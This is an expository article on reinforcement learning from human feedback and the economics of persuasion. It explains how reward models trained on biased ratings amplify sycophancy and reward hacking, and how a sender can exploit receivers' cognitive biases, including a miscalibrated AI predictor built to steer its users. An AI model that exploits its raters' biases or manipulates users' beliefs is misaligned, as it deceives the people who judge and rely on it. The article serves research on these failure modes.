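# Optimizing AI outputs against evaluators with systematic cognitive biases

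## Training on ratings and the standard theory of persuasion

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on ratings. People read a model's answers and record which ones they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more common. An evaluator, or rater, is a person who makes these judgments or an AI model used in that person's place.

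Some of the mistakes raters make are random, but others are systematic. For example, people cling to a first impression or judge a long document from the part they have read. A model trained to earn high ratings can therefore raise its score either by giving better answers or by giving answers that happen to fit the raters' biases, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which it did.

Machine learning researchers have worked out how ratings change a model's behavior, and economists have a theory, called persuasion, of how one party chooses information to influence another's decision. In its standard version, the listener reasons without error, so it is the baseline for studying listeners who make errors.

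### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model already trained to predict the next word on a very large collection of text. Such a model can contain a fact and still answer badly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only this initial training, produces George W. Bush's name and then runs on into Jeb Bush, John McCain and a note about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

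The standard form of the later training has three stages. Developers first collect good example answers and train the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next they generate several answers to each prompt, ask people to compare them, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally they adjust the original model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Companies usually repeat these stages. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the comparisons, prompts and reward models. Some of the comparisons may come from an AI judge, which is easier to scale up but may pass on its own biases.

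RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert places it alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Human preference matters most for qualities like tone and helpfulness, which have no such check.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why raters are asked to compare answers instead of writing ideal ones. Writing is slow and expensive, and politeness or harmlessness has no single correct wording to imitate. Choosing between two drafts is much easier. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested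 checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The record of a comparison like this includes the choice but not the reason for it, so the rater may have rewarded the correct name, the length or the modest tone.

To turn a large pile of such choices into a score for each answer, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden number attached to it, its reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

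P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal rewards give A a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding 10 to every reward would change none of these predictions, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters until the Bradley-Terry formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices that raters made. The purpose of the finished model is to score answers that no rater has seen, so any habit common to the raters' choices carries over to new answers.

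### Random and systematic error

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for some inconsistency in ratings. When two answers' rewards differ by 1, a rater still picks the lower-reward answer 27 percent of the time. Whether such inconsistency does lasting damage depends on whether it systematically favors some kinds of answers over others.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and attentive raters pick A 90 percent of the time. If raters are tired on one comparison in five and pick at random, A's share of the choices falls to 82 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), and the reward gap that fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. This random error makes each comparison less informative, but A stays ahead, and developers can be as sure of the order as they like if they collect enough comparisons.

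Systematic errors lean in one direction, so collecting more ratings makes the wrong result more certain. Suppose that B is wrong, but 60 percent of raters prefer it to A because it sounds confident. A randomly chosen rater has a 60 percent chance of picking B, but the majority of 101 independent raters will pick it about 98 percent of the time. The reward model ends up scoring B about 0.4 above A, which is correct by the model's own standard because the scores accurately predict what raters choose.

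Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, draw a contrast here with verifiable rewards. If a program that checks answers favors wrong ones, the program has a fault that someone can find and fix. A learned reward that favors wrong answers may simply reflect the people who supplied the comparisons. (Not every split among raters involves error, of course. Two people can disagree about whether a short answer beats a long one without either being mistaken.)

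### Pushing a model toward high reward

Once they have a reward model, developers could train the language model to earn the highest score it can. In practice they hold it back, because the reward model is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues warn that a model under this kind of training may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, with no real gain in quality. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

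average reward − (1/λ) × distance from the starting model

The distance is a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model comes to favor answers that the starting model seldom gave. The number λ is the optimization strength. A small λ makes the penalty heavy and keeps the model close to home, while a large λ lets the reward dominate. (Notation varies: Shapira and colleagues write β for λ, and Liu and colleagues write τ for 1/λ.)

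This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper. For a given prompt, the best trained model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × exp(λ × r(y))

If the starting model gives answers A and B to a prompt equally often, and the reward of A is higher by 1, the trained model gives A 73 percent of the time when λ is 1 and 95 percent of the time when λ is 3. In general, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(λ × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward. This holds whether the gap comes from quality or from a mistake that raters share, so training can enlarge a bias.

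Under the formula, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so this idealized training only shifts probability among answers the model could already give. Real training approximates the formula step by step, most often with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization aims at the same solution but trains on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

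Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the starting model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. N controls how strongly answers are selected for high reward, as λ does in training. A single answer has a 10 percent chance of ranking in the top tenth of the starting model's answers by reward, while the best of 16 has an 81 percent chance. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N, like training with a penalty, reweights the starting model's answers toward high reward. For best-of-N this description is exact and doesn't depend on a training algorithm reaching its ideal endpoint.

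### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

So far the rater has appeared only as a source of choices. The theory of persuasion studies how much someone who controls a person's information can change that person's decision. The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011).

The standard theory of persuasion has two parties, a sender and a receiver. The receiver has to act without knowing some fact that matters to her, called the state. Both parties start with the same belief about the state, called the prior. The sender cares what the receiver does, and his interests may differ from hers. He cannot pay or threaten her. He can influence her only through a signal, which in this theory means a rule that sets how likely each possible message is in each state. A medical test is a signal because it comes back positive with one probability if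 the patient is ill and with another if the patient is healthy.

The sender moves first and commits to a signal, which the receiver sees. The signal then produces a message that the sender can neither alter nor hide. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to update her prior to the correct posterior belief given the message, then takes the action that is best for her under that belief. She knows that the sender chose the signal to suit himself.

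Such a receiver can still be manipulated, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show in their main example, in which a prosecutor faces a judge. Both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she convicts when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the full outcome.

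Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits them all. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. It therefore points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows all this, so when the investigation points to guilt, her belief that the defendant is guilty rises to exactly 0.5, and she convicts.

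| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows only 30 percent are guilty. Her verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

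The prosecutor cannot get more convictions than this. If his investigation accused 31 innocent people, only 30 of the 61 accused, or 49 percent, would be guilty, and the judge would stop convicting. He also gains nothing by letting a guilty defendant go unaccused, since each guilty person among the accused makes the accusation more credible and so lets him accuse an innocent person too. As a result, the judge is certain that anyone she acquits is innocent, and she is only just willing to convict the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that versions of both properties hold well beyond this example.

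All 30 of the judge's mistakes in the table are wrongful convictions, even though she has no bias. She believes each person she convicts has a 50% chance of being guilty, and half of them are. Her errors all go one way solely because of the prosecutor's choice of evidence, so lopsided decisions are not enough to show that the person deciding reasons badly.

### Finding the sender's best signal

The prosecutor's solution can be found by a general method that starts with a constraint from Bayes' rule. Before the message arrives, the receiver's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her prior. In the example, her posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is her prior. A distribution of posteriors with this property is called Bayes-plausible.

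Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so for any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors there is a signal that produces it. In that signal, the probability of a message in a given state equals the posterior on that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior on the state. The probability of an accusation is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. This means the sender can first choose the beliefs he wants to create and then work out the investigation that produces them.

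A graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief shows which posteriors he should choose. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If he says nothing, the belief stays at the prior of 0.3 and his payoff is 0. If he splits the prior into two posteriors, his expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the curve at those two beliefs. The best split is the one whose line is highest at the prior. Here that line runs from the point at belief 0 to the point at belief 0.5, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6, the conviction rate in the example.

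Doing this at every possible prior produces a new curve, the smallest concave function lying on or above the old one. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph.) Economists call the operation concavification. One can picture a string pulled tight over the top of the payoff curve. In symbols, with v(μ) for the sender's payoff when the receiver's belief is μ, and τ(μ) for the probability of bringing that belief about, the most the sender can get at prior μ₀ is

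V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) v(μ), over all τ for which Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀

For the prosecutor, V is twice the prior for priors up to 0.5 and 1 for higher priors. So a judge who initially thinks guilt is 10 percent likely would convict 20 percent of the time.

How much the sender should reveal depends on the shape of the payoff curve. He does best to reveal nothing if the curve is concave and everything if it is convex. If it is straight, he is indifferent, because the receiver's beliefs average out to the prior whatever he reveals. The prosecutor's gain therefore depends on the judge having a threshold. Evidence that lowers her belief from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt him, because she would have acquitted anyway, but evidence that raises it to 0.5 changes the verdict.

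All of this assumes that the sender can commit. A prosecutor who had seen the evidence and could report anything he liked would always report guilt, and a judge who understood that would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that the assumption is strong but argue that many institutions come close to it. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and medical researchers who want to publish in major journals must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication between the same two parties would give the sender a larger gain, so V(μ₀) is still an upper limit where commitment is doubtful.

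### Why a Bayesian receiver cannot lose

The judge in the example gained nothing from the investigation, but she lost nothing either. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, note that the receiver always ends up at least as well off as she would have been with no information. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, give the usual reason, that she can always ignore the message and do what she would have done anyway.

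After any message, the receiver picks the best action given her posterior, so she expects to do at least as well as with her default action, which for the judge is acquittal. Because her posteriors average out to the prior, the default action is worth the same on average across all possible messages as it was before any message arrived. On average, then, she does at least as well as she would have without the messages.

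This guarantee is modest because it compares the judge's result with that of someone who knows nothing, not with the result she could have had with better evidence. She could have been right every time under a fully revealing investigation, but the prosecutor's design held her to 70 percent, the minimum the guarantee allows. The guarantee also covers only her average result across cases, so it doesn't protect the 30 innocent people she convicts.

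The guarantee also depends on the receiver's belief being correct. The first step holds only because the action that looks best to her is the best one given the evidence. If a prosecutor accused all 100 defendants, a judge who took every accusation as proof would convict them all and be right 30 times, whereas she would have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone. Errors in reading evidence can therefore leave a receiver worse off than if she had heard nothing, and de Clippel and Zhang (2022) study when persuasion has this effect in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*. Not every error does this harm, since Pan and colleagues prove that a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior toward the correct posterior keeps the full guarantee.

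## Evaluators whose errors follow a rule

No single theory covers every way of misreading evidence, but the problem becomes manageable when a receiver's errors are regular enough for the sender to predict what she will believe after each message. The sender can then plan around her bias, much as the prosecutor planned around the judge's threshold for conviction. De Clippel and Zhang identify a large class of biases for which the standard method of finding the best signal needs only one change.

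### Correct beliefs and held beliefs

A receiver in this class behaves as if she first works out the correct posterior, ν, and then replaces it with another belief, D(ν), on which she acts. She need not actually compute ν, as long as her final belief is the one this procedure would give. The map D, called a distortion function, may depend on her prior but must be the same for every signal the sender might choose. De Clippel and Zhang assume that the sender reasons correctly, since someone who works hard at persuasion will probably also take care over the probabilities.

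The simplest example is conservatism, in which the receiver moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. With prior μ₀ and a degree of conservatism χ between 0 and 1,

D(ν) = χμ₀ + (1 − χ)ν

At χ = 0 the receiver is Bayesian, and at χ = 1 she never changes her mind. If her prior is 0.3, χ is 0.25 and the evidence justifies a belief of 0.7, she ends up at 0.6. Replacing μ₀ with another fixed belief pulls her toward that belief instead of her prior.

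Economists more often use a rule that David Grether proposed in 1980, which works with odds. If the probability of guilt is 0.3, the odds of guilt are 3 to 7, or 0.43. The strength of a message is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the message is when the defendant is guilty than when he is innocent. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The Grether rule raises each of them to a power first:

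odds held = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Bayes' rule is the case a = b = 1. When a is below 1, the receiver underweights the prior odds of guilt, which is base-rate neglect. She underweights the evidence when b is below 1 and overweights it when b is above 1. As a distortion function, the receiver's rule turns the correct posterior odds into (correct odds)^b × (prior odds)^(a − b).

Conservatism and a low b both describe people who respond too little to evidence, but they differ when the evidence is conclusive. A message that could never occur if the defendant were innocent has an infinite likelihood ratio, so a receiver who follows the Grether rule becomes certain of guilt whatever her b. The conservative receiver with χ = 0.25 and a prior of 0.3 raises her belief in guilt only to 0.825.

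De Clippel and Zhang also show that an updating rule has a distortion function exactly when the receiver's belief after a message depends only on how probable that message is in each state relative to the others. Suppose one test comes back positive for 80 percent of the guilty and 40 percent of the innocent, and another for 20 percent of the guilty and 10 percent of the innocent. A positive result on either test is twice as likely under guilt, so the correct posterior is 0.46 for both, and the receiver must hold the same belief after either one. The Grether rule meets this requirement because it uses only the ratio. A person who stops paying attention when a test has too many possible results does not meet it, because her belief then depends on results that did not occur.

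This broad class includes people who start from the wrong prior but update it correctly, people who exaggerate small probabilities when they choose, and, in some models, people who bias their beliefs toward what they want to be true.

For any of these receivers, the sender can go on choosing among Bayes-plausible sets of correct posteriors, because D tells him what she will believe at each one. Only his payoff curve changes. Write v(ν, ν′) for his expected payoff when the correct belief is ν and the receiver acts on ν′. The curve he needs is

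v_D(ν) = v(ν, D(ν))

He then applies concavification as before, pulling the string tight over this curve instead of the old one.

An empty message can move a biased receiver. With a prior of 0.3 and a = 0.5, a test that could never reveal anything still raises her belief to 0.40, because she discounts her prior when she updates. Sending an empty message is therefore no longer the same as staying silent, and the sender has to compare his best signal with silence to find out whether persuasion benefits him.

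### The prosecutor before biased judges

Suppose the prosecutor now faces a judge whose bias he knows. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and the judge still convicts when her own belief reaches 0.5. As a function of the correct posterior, the prosecutor's payoff again jumps from 0 to 1, but the jump is now at ν*, the correct posterior at which the judge's distorted belief reaches 0.5. His best strategy leads to a correct posterior of either 0 or ν*, so she convicts a share 0.3/ν* of all defendants. This share includes every guilty defendant, and the rest are innocent.

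For a conservative judge with χ = 0.25, ν* solves 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75ν* = 0.5, so ν* is about 0.567. For a judge who follows the Grether rule, the accusation must have a likelihood ratio of at least (7/3)^(a/b), so the prosecutor can accuse an innocent defendant with probability (3/7)^(a/b).

| Judge | Correct posterior needed to convict | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
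|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.25 | 0.567 | 53 | 23 | 77 |
| Underweights evidence, b = 0.5 | 0.7 | 43 | 13 | 87 |
| Neglects base rates, a = 0.5 | 0.396 | 76 | 46 | 54 |
| Overweights evidence, b = 2 | 0.396 | 76 | 46 | 54 |

Two of these biases help the judge. A judge who responds too little to evidence forces the prosecutor to bring better evidence, so he accuses fewer innocent people. The other two hurt her, because with either one she gets only 54 verdicts in 100 right, fewer than the 70 she would get by acquitting everyone. The rows for those two biases match because only the ratio a/b matters when the threshold is 0.5. A judge whose a is very close to 0 would convict nearly everyone on almost no evidence. De Clippel and Zhang cite several studies of real judges who make statistical errors, including base-rate neglect.

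Pan and colleagues prove that conservatism never leaves a receiver worse off than silence. Their proof uses the fact that the difference in expected payoff between two actions changes at a constant rate as belief moves along a straight line. If convicting looks better than acquitting after a judge has moved part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, it would look even better if she moved the whole way. So a conservative judge sometimes fails to convict when she should, but she never convicts when the evidence favors acquittal. A judge who neglects base rates can overshoot the correct posterior and convict on evidence that doesn't justify it.

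More conservatism is better for the judge only up to a point. The formula that Pan and colleagues give for the cutoff is, in the notation used here,

ν* = μ₀ + (0.5 − μ₀) / (1 − χ)

In this example ν* reaches 1 when χ is about 0.71. At that point she convicts only on proof of guilt, and every verdict is right. If χ is any higher, even proof cannot bring her belief to 0.5, so she acquits everyone and the number of correct verdicts falls back to 70.

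The table also assumes that the prosecutor adapts to the judge's bias. If he mistook the conservative judge for a Bayesian one, his accusations would raise her belief only to 0.45 and she would acquit everyone, so she is better off when he knows her bias. The judge who neglects base rates would benefit from the same mistake, reaching 70 correct verdicts instead of 54. Even a conservative receiver can be better or worse off when the sender knows her bias. Pan and colleagues construct an example in which she has three possible actions. When χ is 0.8, her average payoff is 0.33 with a sender who knows her bias and zero with one who thinks she is Bayesian. When χ is two-thirds, it is 0.25 with the informed sender and 0.30 with the mistaken one.

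De Clippel and Zhang find the same protective effect in a market. A firm decides what to reveal about how well its product suits a customer. She buys if she expects the match to be worth at least as much as her alternative. Suppose match quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the alternative is worth 0.6. The firm does best to tell her only whether quality is above some cutoff. If she is Bayesian, the cutoff is 0.2, because the average quality above 0.2 is exactly 0.6. She then buys many products that are worth less to her than the alternative. If she is conservative with χ equal to two-thirds, the firm has to raise the cutoff to 0.6, so she buys exactly when she should. If χ exceeds 0.8, she never buys.

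### No ranking of biases holds for every sender

These examples suggest that underreaction makes a receiver harder to exploit. Base-rate neglect makes her easier to exploit here, but its effect depends on her prior. The bias pulls her prior toward 50 percent, which helps a prosecutor whose defendants are probably innocent. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.6 and the judge convicts only at 0.8, a Bayesian judge would convict 75 percent of defendants. A judge with a = 0.5 would convict only 72 percent, because her bias moves her prior further from the threshold.

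Receivers can still be partly ranked for a sender who, like the prosecutor, cares about the receiver's action and not about the state. He never does worse with a less conservative receiver, because he can lead her to every belief that a more conservative receiver could reach, and to others.

This stops being true once the sender's payoff depends on the state, as de Clippel and Zhang show in an example with a manager and two employees, Abe and Bob. The manager must decide whether to start a new venture, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and whom to put in charge. Abe gathers the evidence. He gains 1 if he runs a good venture, loses 2 if he runs a bad one, and gets nothing if she doesn't pick him. The manager's interests are similar, except that she prefers Bob if her belief that the venture is good rises above 0.8. Abe therefore has to keep the evidence from pushing her belief past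 that point. With a Bayesian manager, his best signal produces correct posteriors of 0 and 0.8, and his expected gain is 0.25. If the manager is slightly conservative, with χ = 0.1, he can show her evidence that justifies a belief of 0.83 without losing the job to Bob. His expected gain rises to 0.30, so he prefers the conservative manager.

More generally, De Clippel and Zhang prove that if two receivers have different invertible distortion functions, neither receiver is better for the sender in every problem. A distortion function is invertible if different correct posteriors always lead to different held beliefs. The Grether rule and every degree of conservatism below 1 meet this condition. Bayes' rule does too, so a Bayesian receiver is neither the easiest nor the hardest to persuade.

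The proof constructs a problem for two receivers, Ann and Beth, whose rules differ. Because of this difference, some correct posterior leads Ann to a belief that Beth could reach only from a different correct posterior, if at all. De Clippel and Zhang design the receiver's payoffs so that she takes the sender's favored action only at that belief. They also set the sender's payoffs so that the action benefits him at Ann's correct posterior and harms him at Beth's. He can therefore gain from persuading Ann but not Beth. Swapping the two receivers gives a problem in which he prefers Beth.

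The theorem does not rule out extremes outside this class. A receiver who never updates is the worst for any sender, and one who adopts whatever belief the sender suggests is the best.

### When a recommendation is not enough

When the receiver is Bayesian, a sender can replace any elaborate signal with one that only recommends actions, which she willingly follows, and achieve the same result. Economists call this the revelation principle. It holds because the sender can merge all the messages that lead her to choose the same action. Her posterior after the merged message is an average of her posteriors after the separate ones, and an action that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average.

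A biased receiver may respond differently to the merged message. Suppose a buyer knows that a used car comes from batch A, B or C, with equal probability, and that cars from batch C are defective. She will buy only if she thinks the chance of C is at most one in four. The seller says "it isn't from B" if the car is from A, and "it isn't from A" if it is from B. If it is from C, he picks one of these statements at random. His statement is always true, but it gives no information about whether the car is from C, because he would have made one of the two in any case. The correct probability of C stays at one-third, so a Bayesian buyer doesn't buy.

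Now suppose the buyer overweights evidence, with a = 1 and b = 2. The statement "it isn't from B" has probability 1 if the car is from A and one-half if it is from C. She squares these to get 1 and one-quarter, so she puts the chance of C at one in five and buys. She does the same after the other statement and therefore always buys. If the seller replaced both statements with "buy it", he would be saying the same thing about every car, so she would learn nothing. She would still put the chance of C at one-third and would refuse.

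De Clippel and Zhang show that the revelation principle holds if the distortion function maps straight lines to straight lines. Conservatism meets this condition, and so does the Grether rule when b = 1, for any a. With three or more states, the principle fails under the Grether rule for every other value of b. If there are only two states, the principle holds as long as stronger evidence always produces a stronger belief. When the principle fails, the sender may need more messages than there are actions to recommend, but never more than there are states, provided that a best signal exists.

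Overweighting evidence also changes which recommendations work best. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies a sender who always wants the receiver to act and who has only two messages. In its example, the state is good with probability 1/7, middling with probability 3/7 and bad with probability 3/7. If the receiver acts, she gains 1 in the good state, loses one-half in the middling state and loses 1 in the bad state. If she is Bayesian, the sender recommends acting whenever the state is good, two-thirds of the time when it is middling, and never when it is bad. She then acts 43 percent of the time.

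If instead b = 2, his best strategy is to urge action in the bad state as well, one-third of the time. This raises his success rate to 57 percent, compared with 49 percent if he misled her only in the middling state. The receiver squares the probability of each message, treating a one-third chance of bad advice as one-ninth, so bad advice counts for less when he spreads it thinly over several states. Dominiak and colleagues find that misweighting the prior has no such effect on the form of the best signal, although it can change how often the sender misleads.

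### Repeating the same evidence

Some common errors have no distortion function. One is reading each section of a document separately and then averaging the conclusions, because the reader's final belief depends on how the author divided up the evidence. Another is sometimes mistaking evidence against one's view for evidence in its favor. De Clippel and Zhang also exclude some models of people who choose how attentive to be.

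The most important exclusion is correlation neglect, which means treating messages that share a source as independent. Someone who reads the same report in three newspapers and counts it as three reports makes this mistake. The second and third copies leave the correct posterior where it was but move her belief further, so no fixed map can connect the two. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, likewise places correlation neglect outside the framework. (He and Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study another complication, which is that some biased receivers reach different beliefs when messages arrive one after another instead of together.)

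If the sender always sends K identical copies of each message, a receiver with correlation neglect multiplies her prior odds by the same likelihood ratio K times. She therefore behaves like someone following the Grether rule with a = 1 and b = K. Normally b is a trait of the receiver that the sender can't change, but here he sets it by choosing how many copies to send.

*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) gives a formula for this case. In the prosecutor's problem, a prosecutor who sends K copies of the same signal can accuse an innocent defendant with probability (3/7)^(1/K) and still win a conviction.

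| Copies of each message | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 76 | 54 |
| 3 | 83 | 47 |
| 10 | 94 | 36 |
| 100 | 99 | 31 |

As the number of copies grows, the conviction rate approaches 100 percent and the judge's accuracy falls toward 30 percent, the share of defendants who are guilty. The evidence behind each accusation becomes almost worthless, but the judge still convicts because it is repeated. Repetition does not affect the judge who averages her conclusions, because the average of ten identical conclusions is the same conclusion.

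A sender can do still more damage if he coordinates different messages instead of copying one. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a sender who wants the receiver to be wrong. There are two equally likely states, and he succeeds when she puts at least two-thirds probability on the false one. He can succeed a third of the time with one message, and 41 percent of the time with two copies of a slightly less informative message. He can never succeed more than half the time by copying alone, because a message that points to a state has to occur more often when that state is true.

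The sender can fool the receiver exactly half the time with three messages that are not copies of each other. Each message is right two-thirds of the time, and the receiver knows this. Half the time, the sender makes all three messages correct. The other half, he makes two wrong and one right. The receiver thinks the messages are independent, so she lets the right one cancel one of the wrong ones, and the remaining wrong message brings her belief in the false state to two-thirds. By concentrating the correct messages in the cases where he doesn't try to fool her, the sender can use more wrong ones in the cases where he does. Someone who understood this design would always learn the true state, because a unanimous set is always right and a two-to-one majority is always wrong. With ten messages that are each right 60 percent of the time, the sender can fool her in two cases out of three.

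Levy and colleagues prove that the sender can pick any belief for each state and, with enough messages, bring the receiver as close to it as he wants, with probability approaching 1. Under mild conditions, his payoff approaches what he would get if he could set her beliefs directly. This works because the receiver assumes the messages are independent, so she expects them to split in nearly fixed proportions. With many messages, even a small departure from those proportions looks to her like overwhelming evidence, so the sender can arrange messages that are individually almost uninformative to produce whatever departure he needs.

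Levy and colleagues say that this is a worst case, because the receiver suspects no correlation at all and the sender can commit to his design and use as many messages as he wants. Still, two copies are enough to harm the judge as much as base-rate neglect of a = 0.5, and they cite several experiments in which people show correlation neglect. Correlation neglect is also an exception to the rule that biases cannot be ranked. Any sender does at least as well with this receiver as with a Bayesian one, since he can always send her a single message.

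A sender can also control the size of the error by misstating probabilities to someone who trusts them. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, consider the designer of an AI predictor whose users take its forecasts at face value. Calibrated forecasts match how often events occur, so events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. The designer can miscalibrate the forecasts up to a fixed average error, and does so to steer users' decisions. When her payoff depends only on what users do, her best predictor is overconfident at the high end, underconfident at the low end, and accurate in between.

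If the prosecutor could report a probability of guilt that the judge would simply believe, an allowed average error of just 0.05 would let him raise the conviction rate from 60 to 70 percent. Feng and Tang show that their problem is equivalent to persuading a receiver whose bias varies from message to message, where the sender chooses the bias under a limit on its total size. In that form, a version of the revelation principle holds again.

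### When the sender knows only that the receiver is roughly Bayesian

So far we have assumed that the sender knows exactly how the receiver errs. A sender who meets the same receiver many times may be able to learn this from her choices, but often he will know only that her beliefs are roughly right. The Bayesian solution is then fragile, because the prosecutor's best signal raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5. If she errs even slightly toward innocence, he loses every conviction.

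De Clippel and Zhang suggest that a cautious sender should plan for the worst belief the receiver might hold. Suppose the prosecutor is sure only that the judge's belief will fall within 0.05 of the correct posterior. He then has to aim for a correct posterior of 0.55, which moves the step in his payoff curve, and concavification works as before. His guaranteed conviction rate falls from 60 to about 55 percent. His doubts about the judge's reasoning lead him to give her better evidence, so if she convicts everyone he accuses, her accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent.

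A prosecutor who knew that every error would favor him would gain only a little more, since he could aim for a posterior of 0.45 and convict 67 percent of defendants. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) prove a general version of both limits. They measure errors by how much the receiver loses by choosing a worse action. If her payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the probability she assigns to every event is within ε of the correct posterior, she loses at most 2ε. When such losses are small, the sender's best achievable payoff stays close to what he could get from a Bayesian receiver, whether her mistakes help or hurt him.

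Their result requires that each of the receiver's actions be uniquely best in at least one state. The judge meets this condition, since convicting is best if the defendant is guilty and acquitting if he is innocent. Without this condition, tiny errors by the receiver can greatly change the sender's payoff. Chen and Lin give an example with two equally likely states. The sender wants a certain action in one state, where the receiver is indifferent, but the receiver prefers the other action in the other state. If the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor, the sender earns one-half. If she may choose any action that is nearly as good as the best, she can always take the one he dislikes, and he earns nothing. The upper limit can also fail when the receiver learns how to respond over many rounds. Chen and Lin find a case where the sender does much better against such a learner than against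 a Bayesian receiver.

The prosecutor strengthened his evidence under uncertainty because he had a threshold to clear. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2022) studies a problem with no threshold, in which caution leads the sender to withhold information. The receiver estimates an unknown quantity, and the sender wants her estimate to be close to k times the true value. If she is Bayesian and k is above one-half, he does best by telling her everything.

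If the receiver's estimate may be off by some amount in any direction and the sender prepares for the worst, telling her everything is risky because, except when k = 1, a given error hurts him more the further her estimate has moved from its starting point. When the possible error is large, full disclosure is worse for him than silence. He does better still by reporting the exact value only when it is extreme and saying nothing otherwise. In the wider class of problems that Massicot and Langbort analyze, the sender shares less as the receiver departs further from Bayes' rule, which leaves her worse off.

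## Anchoring

People's estimates tend to stay close to values they have just encountered, even irrelevant ones. Psychologists call this anchoring. The classic demonstration comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 article by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

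An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by too little.

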